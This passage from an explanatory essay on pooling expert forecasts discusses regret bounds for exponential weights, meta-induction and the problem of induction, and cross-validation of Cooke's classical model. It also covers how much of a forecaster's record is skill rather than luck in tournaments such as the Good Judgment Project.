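| Best bookmaker so far | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Equal weights | 2.54 | 3.79 |
| Bayesian weights | 1.06 | 4.65 |

Exponential weights stayed closer to the best bookmaker than equal weights did, but the difference was too small to matter in practice: 3.79 over 10,087 tennis matches, or less than 0.0004 per match. The faster learning rate also did better than the one with the best guarantee. This makes sense because the guarantee is for the worst case, and real bookmakers don't set their odds to make the analyst's forecasts fail.

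The analyst can set a more demanding target, the best fixed mixture of experts instead of the best single one, by treating each mixture as an expert. Two experts can be mixed in steps of 10% in 11 ways, so the bound on regret rises from 1.4 to 4.8. For the experts who say 0.8 and 0.6, the benefit of mixing is larger than this increase of 3.4. If the event happens 700 times in 1,000, the equal mixture has a total Brier loss of 210, which is 10 less than either expert's. Ten experts have 92,378 such mixtures, which raises the bound from 4.6 to 22.9, or 0.023 per question over 1,000 questions. *AdaWeather* (2026) uses this stricter benchmark for weather forecasts scored by the CRPS. It derives a non-linear rule whose regret against the best mixture grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts, so the regret per forecast still shrinks towards zero.

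All these bounds for the Brier score require the loss to stay between 0 and 1, but squared errors for quantities such as prices have no upper limit. In *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss*, Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2025) adjust the learning rate to the largest loss seen so far. Their regret bound is proportional to that loss, so a single error ten times larger than any before it can raise the bound by a factor of a hundred.

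### An answer to Hume?

A guarantee that needs no assumption about the future appeals to philosophers. Induction projects observed patterns onto unobserved cases, and David Hume argued that its past success cannot justify it, because arguing from past success is itself inductive. Hans Reichenbach replied in the twentieth century that induction will work if any method does. But a clairvoyant might succeed in a world too irregular for induction.

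The philosopher Gerhard Schurz avoids this problem with what he calls meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of forecasting methods. If a clairvoyant predicted well, she would soon have most of the weight in the pool. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) uses exponential weights and shows that, for any convex loss between 0 and 1, the average regret with m methods and n predictions is at most 1.77√(ln m / n). For ten methods and 1,000 predictions this is 0.085, much looser than the bound for the Brier score because it also covers losses such as the plain distance between forecast and outcome.

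Schurz first shows mathematically that meta-induction will do about as well as the best available method, whatever happens. He then observes that inductive methods have the best record so far, so meta-induction favours them. He concludes that people are justified in relying on induction, and that the argument isn't circular because the mathematical result doesn't depend on experience.

Most of the criticism concerns the second step. Sterkenburg notes that the method with the largest weight may not determine the forecast. If science has 10% of the weight and 90 rivals with 1% each all disagree with it, the pooled forecast follows the rivals. Science therefore needs a record so much better than its rivals' that it gets almost all the weight. Even then, in Sterkenburg's view, the argument justifies following science only "for now", since later outcomes could shift the weights. He still considers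 this an important result.

Schurz replies that support for any scientific theory also depends on the evidence so far. He takes more seriously the related objection that the standard framework covers only the next event. He responds by extending it to forecasts of distant events, and argues that past records can favour methods that don't depend on the order of events and so apply to the distant future as much as to tomorrow. He accepts that this doesn't justify belief in laws that hold forever.

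Leah Henderson doubts that a justification can pass from meta-induction to ordinary induction merely because their forecasts nearly agree. Tossing a coin is not a good way to forecast, even if the result happens to match a careful calculation. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, agrees that such a condition would be too strong and argues that his account needs only a much weaker one. David Wolpert, known for the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, objects that Schurz's account favours prior probabilities friendly to induction. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denies that his account depends on any prior. The mathematics supports him on this point, because the bound holds for each sequence of outcomes, however probable it is.

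The choice of methods to include is harder to defend. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, argues that the guarantee must also hold when people keep proposing new methods. *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) extends the guarantee to collections of methods that grow less than exponentially. Exponential growth is the limit because the regret per question depends on ln N divided by the number of questions, which doesn't shrink to zero if N grows exponentially.

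Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, grants the first step and raises two problems for the second. The first problem is that nobody can check induction's record without first saying which methods count as inductive. One proposal is to let the background facts of each field decide, but Bakshi replies that this conflicts with judging methods by their records. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. This was a good inference given what chemists knew, but it had no record of success behind it. The second problem is that many rules have exactly the same record as induction. One of them agrees with induction up to today and predicts the opposite from tomorrow. Equal records earn equal weights, so a pool of just these two would give a 50% chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

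Schurz can answer that nobody has ever used such a rule, and that his claim is about methods people actually use. That is reasonable, but someone then has to exclude absurd methods before any weighting begins, for reasons other than their track records. The same is true of a panel of experts, because a regret bound compares the pool only with the people on the panel and doesn't help choose them.

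### Changing experts, skipped questions and late outcomes

Exponential weights can be slow to react when the best expert changes. Suppose one expert forecasts perfectly for 100 questions while another always says 0.5, and then they swap roles. At the swap, the second expert is 25 points behind. She then gains 0.25 per question, so she needs another 100 questions to reach equal weight.

The fixed-share rule, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, keeps trailing experts in play. After each update, the analyst takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among everyone:

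new wᵢ = (1 − α)wᵢ + α/N.

With α = 0.01, the second expert's weight never falls below about 4%, and she catches up after 21 questions instead of 100. Until the swap, keeping her in the pool adds a negligible loss of about 0.0004 per question.

But the guarantee becomes much weaker. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives regret on the order of m ln(NT) for losses such as the Brier score, where N is the number of experts and T the number of questions. The benchmark is the best sequence of experts with at most m changes. For ten experts, 1,000 questions and three changes, a suitable α gives a bound of about 59, compared with 4.6 when the benchmark is a single expert. Each change adds about 16. The benchmark is also much harder to match, because both the experts and the times of the changes are chosen in hindsight.

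The analyst has to choose α without knowing how often the best expert will change. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) tries both 0.01 and one divided by the number of forecasts whose outcomes have arrived. The first value is suitable when the best expert changes about once in a hundred questions, and the second when the best expert changes about once in the whole record.

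Sometimes an expert is better only under certain conditions, such as recessions. Oelrich and colleagues base the weights on how well each expert did on past questions asked in similar conditions. If there were none, they weight the experts equally. Their method did better than the usual optimised linear pools at forecasting economic indicators and the daily use of rental bikes. The drawback is that each weight depends on fewer past questions.

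Experts who skip questions need a different adjustment. Giving them a loss of zero would reward them for not answering, and comparing average scores would reward them for choosing easy questions. It is better to pool only the experts who answered, then treat each absent expert as if she had given the pool's forecast. Skipping a question then doesn't change her loss relative to the pool's, and the original proof still works. On the questions she did answer, the pool's total loss exceeds hers by at most 2 ln N. But for someone on a panel of ten who answered only 20 of 1,000 questions, that is again up to 0.23 per question, so the guarantee is weak for people who seldom take part.

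Late outcomes also weaken the guarantee. If there is a new question every week and each answer arrives ten weeks later, the analyst can keep ten sets of weights and use each for every tenth question. The original bound applies to each set, so with ten experts the total bound rises from 4.6 to 46, or 0.046 per question over 1,000 questions. The practical effect may be much smaller when the experts' relative accuracy is stable. Vovk and Zhdanov found that their graphs looked the same when they did not update the weights between simultaneous matches, although that is a very short delay.

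In economics, forecasters often predict the same quantity several periods ahead, and *From Many Models, One* (2025) measures regret separately for each horizon. Official figures also change after publication. Exponential weights are easy to correct after a revision because they depend only on total losses, so the analyst can replace the old score with the new one. But this doesn't correct forecasts already made with the wrong weights. If no outcomes ever arrive, the weights stay equal.

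## Do performance weights win on questions that did not set them?

The classical model has no mathematical guarantee comparable to the one for exponential weights. Analysts set its weights using ten or fifteen seed questions, then apply them to target questions whose answers may not be known for decades. Researchers have argued about whether this improves forecasts since Cooke and Goossens (2008) released data from 45 studies in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*. Performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 44 of those studies, but the scores came from the same seed questions that had set the weights.

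### Leaving out one question

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one seed from a study, set the weights on the others, and used those weights to forecast the missing one. He repeated this for every seed and scored all the forecasts together. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he tried. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in at least 9 of 14 studies about 21% of the time.

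In 2008, Lin and Cheng repeated the test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights. They extended it to 40 studies in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), and the advantage was no longer significant. Colson and Cooke warn that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against Excalibur, the standard software for the classical model, and that some of their scores differ greatly from the published ones.

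Cooke's more basic objection is that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates this with two experts who forecast coin tosses. One always gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other always gives it 0.2. The analyst weights them by Bayes' theorem. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights, and the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5.

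If one tail is removed, the remaining five heads and four tails favour the first expert by four to one, so the pool gives heads 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It therefore gives the missing tail only 0.32. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the pool gives the actual outcome 0.32 every time. Over all ten tosses, these forecasts give the actual outcomes about 1% of the joint probability that the equal pool gives them. In general, removing a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly.

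In Cooke's coin-toss example, Brier scores help to separate a flaw in the test from a real weakness in the weights. The equal pool scores 0.25 on every toss, while the performance-weighted pool scores 0.46 when tosses are left out one at a time. On new tosses of a fair coin, a pool that gives heads a probability of 0.68 would score 0.28 on average. So only about 15% of the performance-weighted pool's extra penalty comes from being wrong about the coin. The rest arises because the left-out toss always goes against the pool.

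But a perfectly balanced record is the worst case for this test. With seven heads and three tails, leaving out one toss at a time gives performance weights a score of 0.22, which is better than equal weights. The pool based on all ten tosses would score 0.34 on new tosses of a fair coin, so the test makes performance weights look much too good. Over every record that a fair coin can produce, these errors cancel exactly, and the average score is 0.31, which is what weights based on nine tosses would score on a tenth. Performance weights do worse than equal weights in this example because the experts are equally good and the analyst keeps mistaking luck for skill.

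Cooke is therefore right that the test can mislead in a single study, but averaging over many studies may remove the bias. His objection is stronger against Clemen's version, which computes one calibration score for all the forecasts together instead of averaging separate scores, so the errors may not cancel.

Real weights can be as unstable as those in the example. A study of atmospheric dispersion for nuclear regulators had eight experts and 23 seeds. With all the seeds included, one expert had 77% of the weight and another had 23%. Removing one seed gave the first expert all the weight, while removing a different one left the first with 41% and the second with 59%. Cooke presents these swings as a reason to distrust the test, but they are also a reason to distrust the weights, because an analyst who had written one fewer question could have given the client a very different forecast.

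### Splitting the seeds

Cooke prefers to divide the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set. In 2008 he split 13 studies in half and tested the weights from each half on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Luck would produce that result about once in 800 times if the comparisons were independent, but they were not, because both halves of a study came from the same experts.

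Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Ten seeds can be split in 1,022 ways and seventeen in 131,070. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 45 of the 62 studies, and Cooke reports an average ratio of 2.46 between the two scores. Some of the 62 were parts of larger studies, which Eggstaff and his co-authors had divided to save computing time. When Colson and Cooke excluded these and the studies that overlapped with their own sample, performance weights had the higher score in 31 of the remaining 40.

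Colson and Cooke then corrected some errors in the same code and applied it to 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. The table shows how performance weights did with training sets of different sizes. The ratio is the combined score of performance weights divided by that of equal weights, averaged over the studies with a geometric mean.

| Share of seeds in the training set | Studies won, out of 33 | Average ratio |
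|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 20 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 |
| 70% | 26 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 |
| All seeds, tested on the same seeds | 32 | 3.36 |

Performance weights lose most, but not all, of their advantage on questions that did not set them. Colson and Cooke favour the 80% split because the weights are then fairly stable and close to those the study used. If the methods were equally good, 26 or more wins in 33 would happen about once in a thousand times. Averaging over all the training sizes gives 23 wins and a ratio of 1.32, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

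The studies may not all be independent, since six of the 33 were about grants to enrol children in health insurance. Performance weights won all six at the 80% split. Counting them as a single study would leave 21 wins in 28, which would still happen by luck less than 1% of the time. The result also held when the collection grew to 49 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) reported 42 wins, with an average ratio of 1.63, in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*.

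Cooke's objection to leaving out one question also applies to these tests, because with ten seeds the 80% split leaves out only two. In the coin example, leaving out two tosses at a time gives performance weights a Brier score of 0.40, not much better than the 0.46 from leaving out one. Performance weights won these tests anyway, so their advantage on the combined score is probably real.

This advantage is for the method in general, however, not for the weights in any one study. The 2018 ice-sheet panel had 20 experts and 16 seeds, which allow 560 training sets of 13 seeds each. Eight experts received some weight on at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 on some sets to 1 on others. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method but cannot validate a particular set of weights.

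### Narrower ranges, worse calibration

On the test questions in the 49 studies, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. They still had a higher combined score because their forecasts were more informative. In the 33 earlier studies, their information score was about double that of equal weights when the training set contained at least half the seed questions.

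Calibration can be lower even when the weights pick the best experts on the panel. Performance weights usually rely on one or two people, so the pool loses much of the width that comes from averaging experts who disagree.

Colson and Cooke regard a difference of about 0.1 in calibration as small, since individual experts' scores often differ by a factor of 10,000. But scores can differ that much only when they are based on many questions. More than half of the 33 studies had exactly ten seeds, so when 80% of the seeds were used to set the weights, each test set had only two questions. With two questions, a pool whose ranges contain both true values scores 0.94 if the values fall on different sides of its medians and 0.36 if they fall on the same side. A pool that misses one of them still scores 0.19.

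The next table gives the average calibration score for pools whose 90% ranges actually contain 90%, 80% or 60% of true values, with the misses split evenly above and below the range. The figures for five questions come from a simulation by Cooke, and those for two questions follow from the formula.

| True values caught by the 90% ranges | Average score, two test questions | Average score, five test questions |
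|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Cooke calls the last case severe overconfidence. With two test questions, a pool like this would still have a higher combined score than a perfectly calibrated one if it were twice as informative (0.65 against 0.56). With five questions, it would score slightly lower (0.46 against 0.50). With such small test sets, a gain in information can therefore easily outweigh a serious loss of calibration.

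The average of 0.43 in the 49 studies is better than that. If all the pools were alike, it would correspond to 90% ranges that contain roughly 75% to 80% of true values. Some clients would accept this in exchange for much narrower ranges, but someone planning a sea wall might not.

The gain in information also doesn't require any skill at choosing experts. In the WHO's study of foodborne disease, individual experts were on average about three times as informative as the equal pools, so an analyst who picked one expert at random would also have got a much more informative forecast. The evidence has to show that performance weights find experts whose narrow ranges are better than other people's. The obvious test is to compare those experts with the same number drawn at random from the panel, which Colson and Cooke did not do.

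Performance weights failed most clearly in the San Diego study, in which eight experts assessed the effectiveness of surgical procedures. When the same ten seeds were used to set and test the weights, performance weights had a combined score of 0.61 and equal weights 0.36. On held-out seeds, performance weights scored lower than equal weights at every training size, with performance-to-equal ratios between 0.27 and 0.58. The full-sample comparison gave no sign of this, but the experts' individual scores were a warning sign, since even the best expert had a calibration score of only 0.03. Unusually, the performance-weighted pool was also less informative than the equally weighted one.

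Across the 33 studies, the ratio at the 80% split averaged 1.54 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 when it was not. The ratio had no clear relation to the number of experts or seeds. An analyst can check the experts' calibration scores before choosing the weights. If nobody on the panel has done well on the seeds, performance weighting offers little benefit. Colson and Cooke also suggest running the cross-validation within each study and considering equal weights if performance weights do better only on the seeds that set them.

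### Other ways of keeping score

Every result so far depends on the combined score, which is also the formula for the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this may automatically favour Cooke's method. Splitting the seeds makes the test questions new, but performance weights are still judged by the score they are designed to maximise. That score lets a doubling of information make up for a halving of the calibration score, and readers who reject this trade-off have no reason to accept the results.

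One alternative is to compare how close the medians are to the true value, which the combined score does not reward. Eggstaff and his co-authors found that the performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. This percentage could depend mostly on a few panels with many seeds. If each test question in each split counts as one prediction, a single study with 22 seeds, the most they allowed, would supply 46 million of the predictions.

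Cooke and colleagues reported that, across the 49 studies, the medians of performance-weighted pools were 58% closer to the truth than a simple average of the experts' medians. By this they mean that the simple average's typical error was 1.58 times as large, so performance weighting reduced the error by 37%. Taking the median of the equally weighted distribution instead would have reduced the error by 22% without any track records. Compared with that median, performance weighting reduced the error by about 18%. Cooke and colleagues also appear to have set the weights on the same questions, so the reduction on new ones would probably be smaller.

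A proper score for the whole distribution would be a better test, because it accounts for both the width of the ranges and the size of the misses. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) develops a version of the CRPS that doesn't depend on each question's units and applies it to 526 experts from 49 studies. It leaves the comparison of combined forecasts to future work.

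Calleo used a proper score on new questions, but only in the simulations where weights without a cut-off clearly beat optimised ones. One simulated panel had six well-calibrated experts and two mildly miscalibrated ones. With independent seeds, the miscalibrated pair received an average of 16% of the total weight under the optimised weights and 12% under the weights without a cut-off. The cut-off concentrated the weight on fewer experts but did not choose them any better.

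For real panels, Colson and Cooke cross-validated only global weights with a cut-off. We therefore don't know whether the cut-off helps on new questions with real experts. We also don't know whether item weights, the version analysts use most often, help on such questions.

### Is the improvement worth the trouble?

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods on several measures. Its 58 experts, in eight groups, forecast 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. The study used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weights.

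Even so, the benefits of performance weights were modest. The median group's calibration score was 0.36 with both equal weights and most kinds of performance weights. In both cases, the 90% ranges contained about 85% of the true values. Optimised weights raised the median information score from 1.14 to about 1.6 and narrowed the ranges by about a tenth of the span of all the experts' answers. But in some groups, their best estimates were less accurate than the median individual's.

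The calibration score in this study was also sensitive to tiny changes in the true values. Two of the true values were zero, but the software required the experts' lower limits to be slightly above zero. When Hemming and colleagues changed those two true values to 0.000011, just above the lowest limit that anyone could give, the median calibration scores of the equal-weighted and performance-weighted pools rose from about 0.36 or less to more than 0.53. This rise is larger than the 0.11 gap between equal and performance weights in the 49 studies.

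Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance, so the decision-maker has to judge whether the benefit justifies the effort. The effort is considerable. They struggled to write questions about the reef that would have answers within three to six months, even though scientists monitor it closely. They think the effort can be justified for a decision that affects Great Lakes fisheries and could end up in court. They recommend that people without the resources for it use an equally weighted group rather than a single expert with impressive credentials.

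They also value seed questions for showing how well the final pool performs, even if that pool weights the experts equally. An analyst who never tests the experts has no such evidence to offer a sceptical client.

### When the real answers arrive

Seeds stand in for the target questions, which are the ones the client asked. Analysts usually know more about what makes a good seed than about whether success on seeds carries over to the target questions. Splitting the seeds cannot test whether it does, because both parts consist of questions whose answers are easy to obtain. Cooke mentions a few studies in which the target questions were later answered, but the published evidence for performance weighting comes almost entirely from tests on split seeds. The "out-of-sample validation" in the study of Asian carp in Lake Erie, for example, was a split-seed test.

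Some of the missing evidence may now be available. The 49 studies include panels on food prices after Brexit and on future antimicrobial resistance in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. Where the forecast dates have passed, an analyst could score the original equal-weighted and performance-weighted forecasts against what happened. A few panels would not settle whether performance weights produce better forecasts, but they would test this directly, which cross-validation does not.

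Epidemic forecasts avoid the problem because official figures arrive within weeks, so every past forecast can serve as a seed for the next. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States from January to June 2021. The forecasts came from 46 computational models and from people on two forecasting websites, 68 on Metaculus and 323 on Good Judgment Open. The researchers chose the weights that would have given the best average score on earlier months, and compared them with equal weights on 12 targets. They used a proper score that approximates the CRPS. Their method averaged the forecasters' quantiles, unlike a linear pool.

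McAndrew and colleagues found that the results depended on how they filled in missing forecasts. When they included everyone who had made a forecast for the current month, performance weights improved the computational models' combined forecast of deaths and made the human one worse. Both results reversed when they included anyone who had ever made a forecast. For cases, performance and equal weights did about equally well when only the current month's forecasters were included. The researchers conclude that the choice between the two is "still unclear" for pools that combine people and models.

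Their data were unlikely to give a clear answer. Even in the last month, they had at most ten past outcomes from which to set weights for dozens or hundreds of forecasters. By the deadline, 71% of the human forecasts were missing, compared with 34% of the models' forecasts, so the researchers filled in much of each human track record. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which deals with similar gaps in surveys of inflation forecasts, still treats equal weighting as the hard-to-beat benchmark.

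The COVID-19 study also tested a different method from the classical model. It used no calibration scores or cut-off and searched directly for the weights with the best past score, a method Cooke rejects. Its mixed results show how little a short and patchy record can support, but they don't refute his approach for a small panel that answers every seed question.

### A test that could settle the matter

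Cooke and his colleagues have published the answers from their panels, so an analyst could address part of the dispute without new experts by repeating the cross-validation with a unit-free proper score. The comparison should include equal weights, performance weights with and without the cut-off, and randomly chosen groups as small as those the cut-off leaves. If performance weights beat the random groups, they identify skilled experts, but if they beat only the equal pool, their advantage may come entirely from narrower ranges.

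The full test requires target questions whose answers will be known within a few years. Each panel would first answer at least 15 seed questions. Before any target resolved, the analyst would publish the weights, the pooled forecasts and the scoring rule, so that nobody could choose a favourable measure afterwards. The report on each panel would also give the share of true values that fell inside the 90% ranges, because a client worried about rare disasters may care more about that share than about the average score.

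The comparison should count panels rather than questions, because one surprise can affect all of a panel's answers. If performance weights truly win in 70% of panels, about 40 panels would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but if they win in only 60%, the same chance would require about 150 panels. Analysts had completed 94 studies with the classical model by 2019, so testing 40 panels is feasible if they choose target questions whose answers will become known.

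## How much of a good record is skill and how much is luck?

Suppose every event in a series has a 0.7 chance of happening. One forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.6. When an event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't, the second forecaster's is better by 0.13 (0.36 against 0.49). The first forecaster therefore leads by an average of 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question. But the standard deviation of the lead on a single question is 0.092, about nine times the average lead.

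After 20 questions, the worse forecaster is ahead if 12 or fewer of the events have happened, which is the case about 23% of the time. The two are tied another 16% of the time. The average lead over n questions has a standard error of 0.092/√n, so about 340 questions are needed before the expected lead is two standard errors. Larger differences in skill show up much sooner:

| The worse forecaster says | Average gap per question | Worse forecaster ahead after 20 questions | Tied after 20 questions | Questions needed for a gap of two standard errors |
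|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 23% | 16% | 340 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 11% | 11% | 84 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 5% | 7% | 37 |

These figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions, so a surprising outcome affects both scores. If they answered different questions, luck would affect each score separately, and each forecaster would need about 1,700 questions instead of 340, even if all the questions were equally hard.

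Good forecasters can also lose to bad ones on real questions. In 2011, the Good Judgment Project asked its volunteers whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the past rate of such events, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks went by. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that trained teams scored 1.44 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31.

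### Why the top scorer is partly lucky

An average score can be split into a skill part, which would remain if the forecaster answered endlessly many similar questions, and a luck part. The share of the variation between forecasters' scores that comes from skill is called the reliability:

r = (variance of skill) / (variance of skill + variance of luck).

Suppose 100 forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.20, their skill has a standard deviation of 0.02, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.10 on each question. Over 25 questions, the luck in an average score has a standard deviation of 0.10/√25 = 0.02, the same as skill, so the reliability is 0.5. The best of the 100 scores will typically be about 0.13, and the forecaster who got it is probably both better than average and lucky. On the next 25 questions, her expected luck is average, so her expected score is about 0.165, an example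 of regression to the mean. Even if all 100 forecasters were equally skilled, the best would typically score about 0.15 and look like an expert.

The remedy is to shrink each score towards the group mean in proportion to its reliability. If x is a forecaster's score and m is the group mean, the estimate of her skill is

m + r(x − m).

This is the best estimate if skill and luck are both normally distributed. Shrinking narrows the gaps between forecasters without changing their ranking when all the records are equally reliable, but it can change the ranking when some records are longer than others. In the example, a score of 0.14 over 25 questions moves to 0.17, while a score of 0.15 over 100 questions, where the reliability is 0.8, moves only to 0.16. We should therefore expect the second forecaster to do better, despite her worse original score.

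An analyst can estimate the reliability of forecasters' scores by splitting the questions into two halves and correlating the scores on one half with those on the other. Luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other, so a correlation between the scores comes from skill. If the correlation is c, the reliability of the full record is 2c/(1 + c), provided that skill hasn't changed between the halves. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), sufficiently reliable scores require 100 or more questions.

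### Did the superforecasters stay super?

The best-known evidence of lasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, the top 2% of its forecasters each year. About 70% of them kept that status the following year. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites one page of *Superforecasting* for both figures. The book is by Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, and the journalist Dan Gardner.

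The two figures are hard to reconcile. If scores in both years are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% should be in the top 2% the next year. For 70% to stay there, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. Either superforecaster status meant something looser than being in the top 2%, or something after their selection helped the superforecasters stay ahead.

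Much changed for the project's 60 best performers in the second year. The project put them into five teams of 12, and they knew they had been chosen. Mellers and colleagues found that they then made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions instead of 61.

Before the results came in, the project informally asked experts what to expect. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report contradictory answers in *Forecasting Tournaments*. One answer was "Your lucky 'supers' will soon regress toward the mean", but other experts expected talent to last and good company to improve it. As a group, the superforecasters did not regress at all in the second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they defied expectations of regression two years in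 a row.

With a correlation of 0.65 between one year's scores and the next, a group chosen for its high scores should lose about a third of its lead the following year. The superforecasters lost none of theirs, which suggests that their new circumstances, as well as their skill, helped them keep it.

Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, measured the effect of being invited to an elite team by comparing forecasters who had narrowly qualified with others who had narrowly missed. The two groups had nearly the same first-year scores, so a jump in second-year accuracy at the cut-off would be due to the invitation. They found a jump of 0.265 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035. They counted everyone invited, including those who declined, because those who accepted may have been more motivated.

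The estimate applies to people near the cut-off, and it doesn't separate the effect of better teammates from the effect of the flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues proposed experiments to separate the two, such as telling ordinary forecasters that they were "late bloomers" and not giving some superforecasters the label.

Some of the 0.65 correlation may have a similar explanation. Mellers and colleagues kept returning forecasters in any training or team arrangement that continued into the second year, so a lasting benefit of the arrangement would look like lasting personal skill. But luck and favourable treatment can't explain everything. In the project's final season, elite traders who worked alone in a prediction market beat the larger market by 20%. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), a study of 743 forecasters on 199 events, found that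 people who were accurate on one type of question tended to be accurate on others.

An analyst who only wants good forecasts may not care whether a superforecaster's accuracy comes from talent, effort or teammates. But the source matters if she hires a superforecaster to work alone, because the record then partly reflects conditions, such as having teammates, that she hasn't reproduced.

### Correcting for difficulty and timing

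Tournament forecasters choose which questions to answer and when, so their average scores aren't directly comparable. Mellers and colleagues therefore standardised the scores within each question, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A forecaster then gets credit only for doing better than others who answered the same question.

This doesn't correct for timing, which can matter as much as skill. In the project's second year, untrained people working alone had an average score of 0.46 in a question's first week and 0.26 in its last (on the scale from 0 to 2). The superforecasters' average fell from 0.25 to 0.07. An untrained forecaster in the last week was about as accurate as a superforecaster in the first.

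The usual Brier score in these tournaments averages a person's daily scores from her first forecast until the question closes, which rewards waiting. Suppose a question is open for 30 days and the event happens. One forecaster says 60% for the first 15 days and 85% for the rest. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1, she scores 0.16 and then 0.0225 per day, for an average of 0.091. Another makes no forecast until day 16 and then says 85%. She scores 0.0225, although she was never more accurate than the first forecaster.

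One correction gives latecomers the crowd's average score for the days they missed. If the crowd also said 60% for the first 15 days, the second forecaster's score becomes 0.091, the same as the first's. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, object that forecasters can still benefit from waiting, because the crowd's average usually improves as more and better information becomes available. They also argue that late errors should count for more than early ones, since forecasting gets easier as a question nears its end and a late mistake is therefore a stronger sign of poor skill. They propose a time-weighted Brier score, which they tested on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. Using this score changed their conclusions about which forecasters were good, and by this measure training and teamwork might not have helped at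 all.

Schuler and colleagues recommend the version whose weights rise linearly over time, partly because it gives superforecasters better scores than the alternatives do. That is a weak reason, because the project had selected the superforecasters by a different score and then given them advantages. A client who needs early warning may want earlier forecasts to count more, because early accuracy, though harder to achieve, leaves more time to act.

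Another approach is to estimate how hard each question was at each moment and judge forecasters against that. The simplest version is

accuracy = forecaster's skill + easiness of the question + c × log(time left) + luck,

where c is the same for everyone and the analyst estimates all the terms together. A person who forecasts early gets credit for the extra difficulty. Because the model treats forecasters as draws from one population, it also shrinks short records towards the average.

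Item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams, goes further by letting questions differ in how well they reveal skill. In the version used for forecasts,

accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + luck.

In this formula, θ is the forecaster's skill, t is the time left, b₀ is the typical accuracy on the question long before it closes, b₁ is the typical accuracy at the end, and b₂ is how quickly forecasting gets easier. The value of λ is high for questions on which good forecasters do much better than bad ones, and near zero for questions on which everyone does about equally well. When λ is near zero, even a long record tells us little about a forecaster's skill.

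### Two seasons of volunteers and paid workers

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu compared these measures in a later tournament sponsored by the same US intelligence research agency. The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions and 326 volunteers who had made at least five forecasts. The second, in 2019, had 398 questions and 547 paid workers from an online labour market. Nobody joined an elite team between the two halves of a season, so the tournament provides cleaner evidence that accuracy persists than the superforecasters' record does.

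| Correlation between accuracy in the two halves of the season | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores standardised within questions | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Adjusted for difficulty and timing | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Item response theory | 0.36 | 0.66 |

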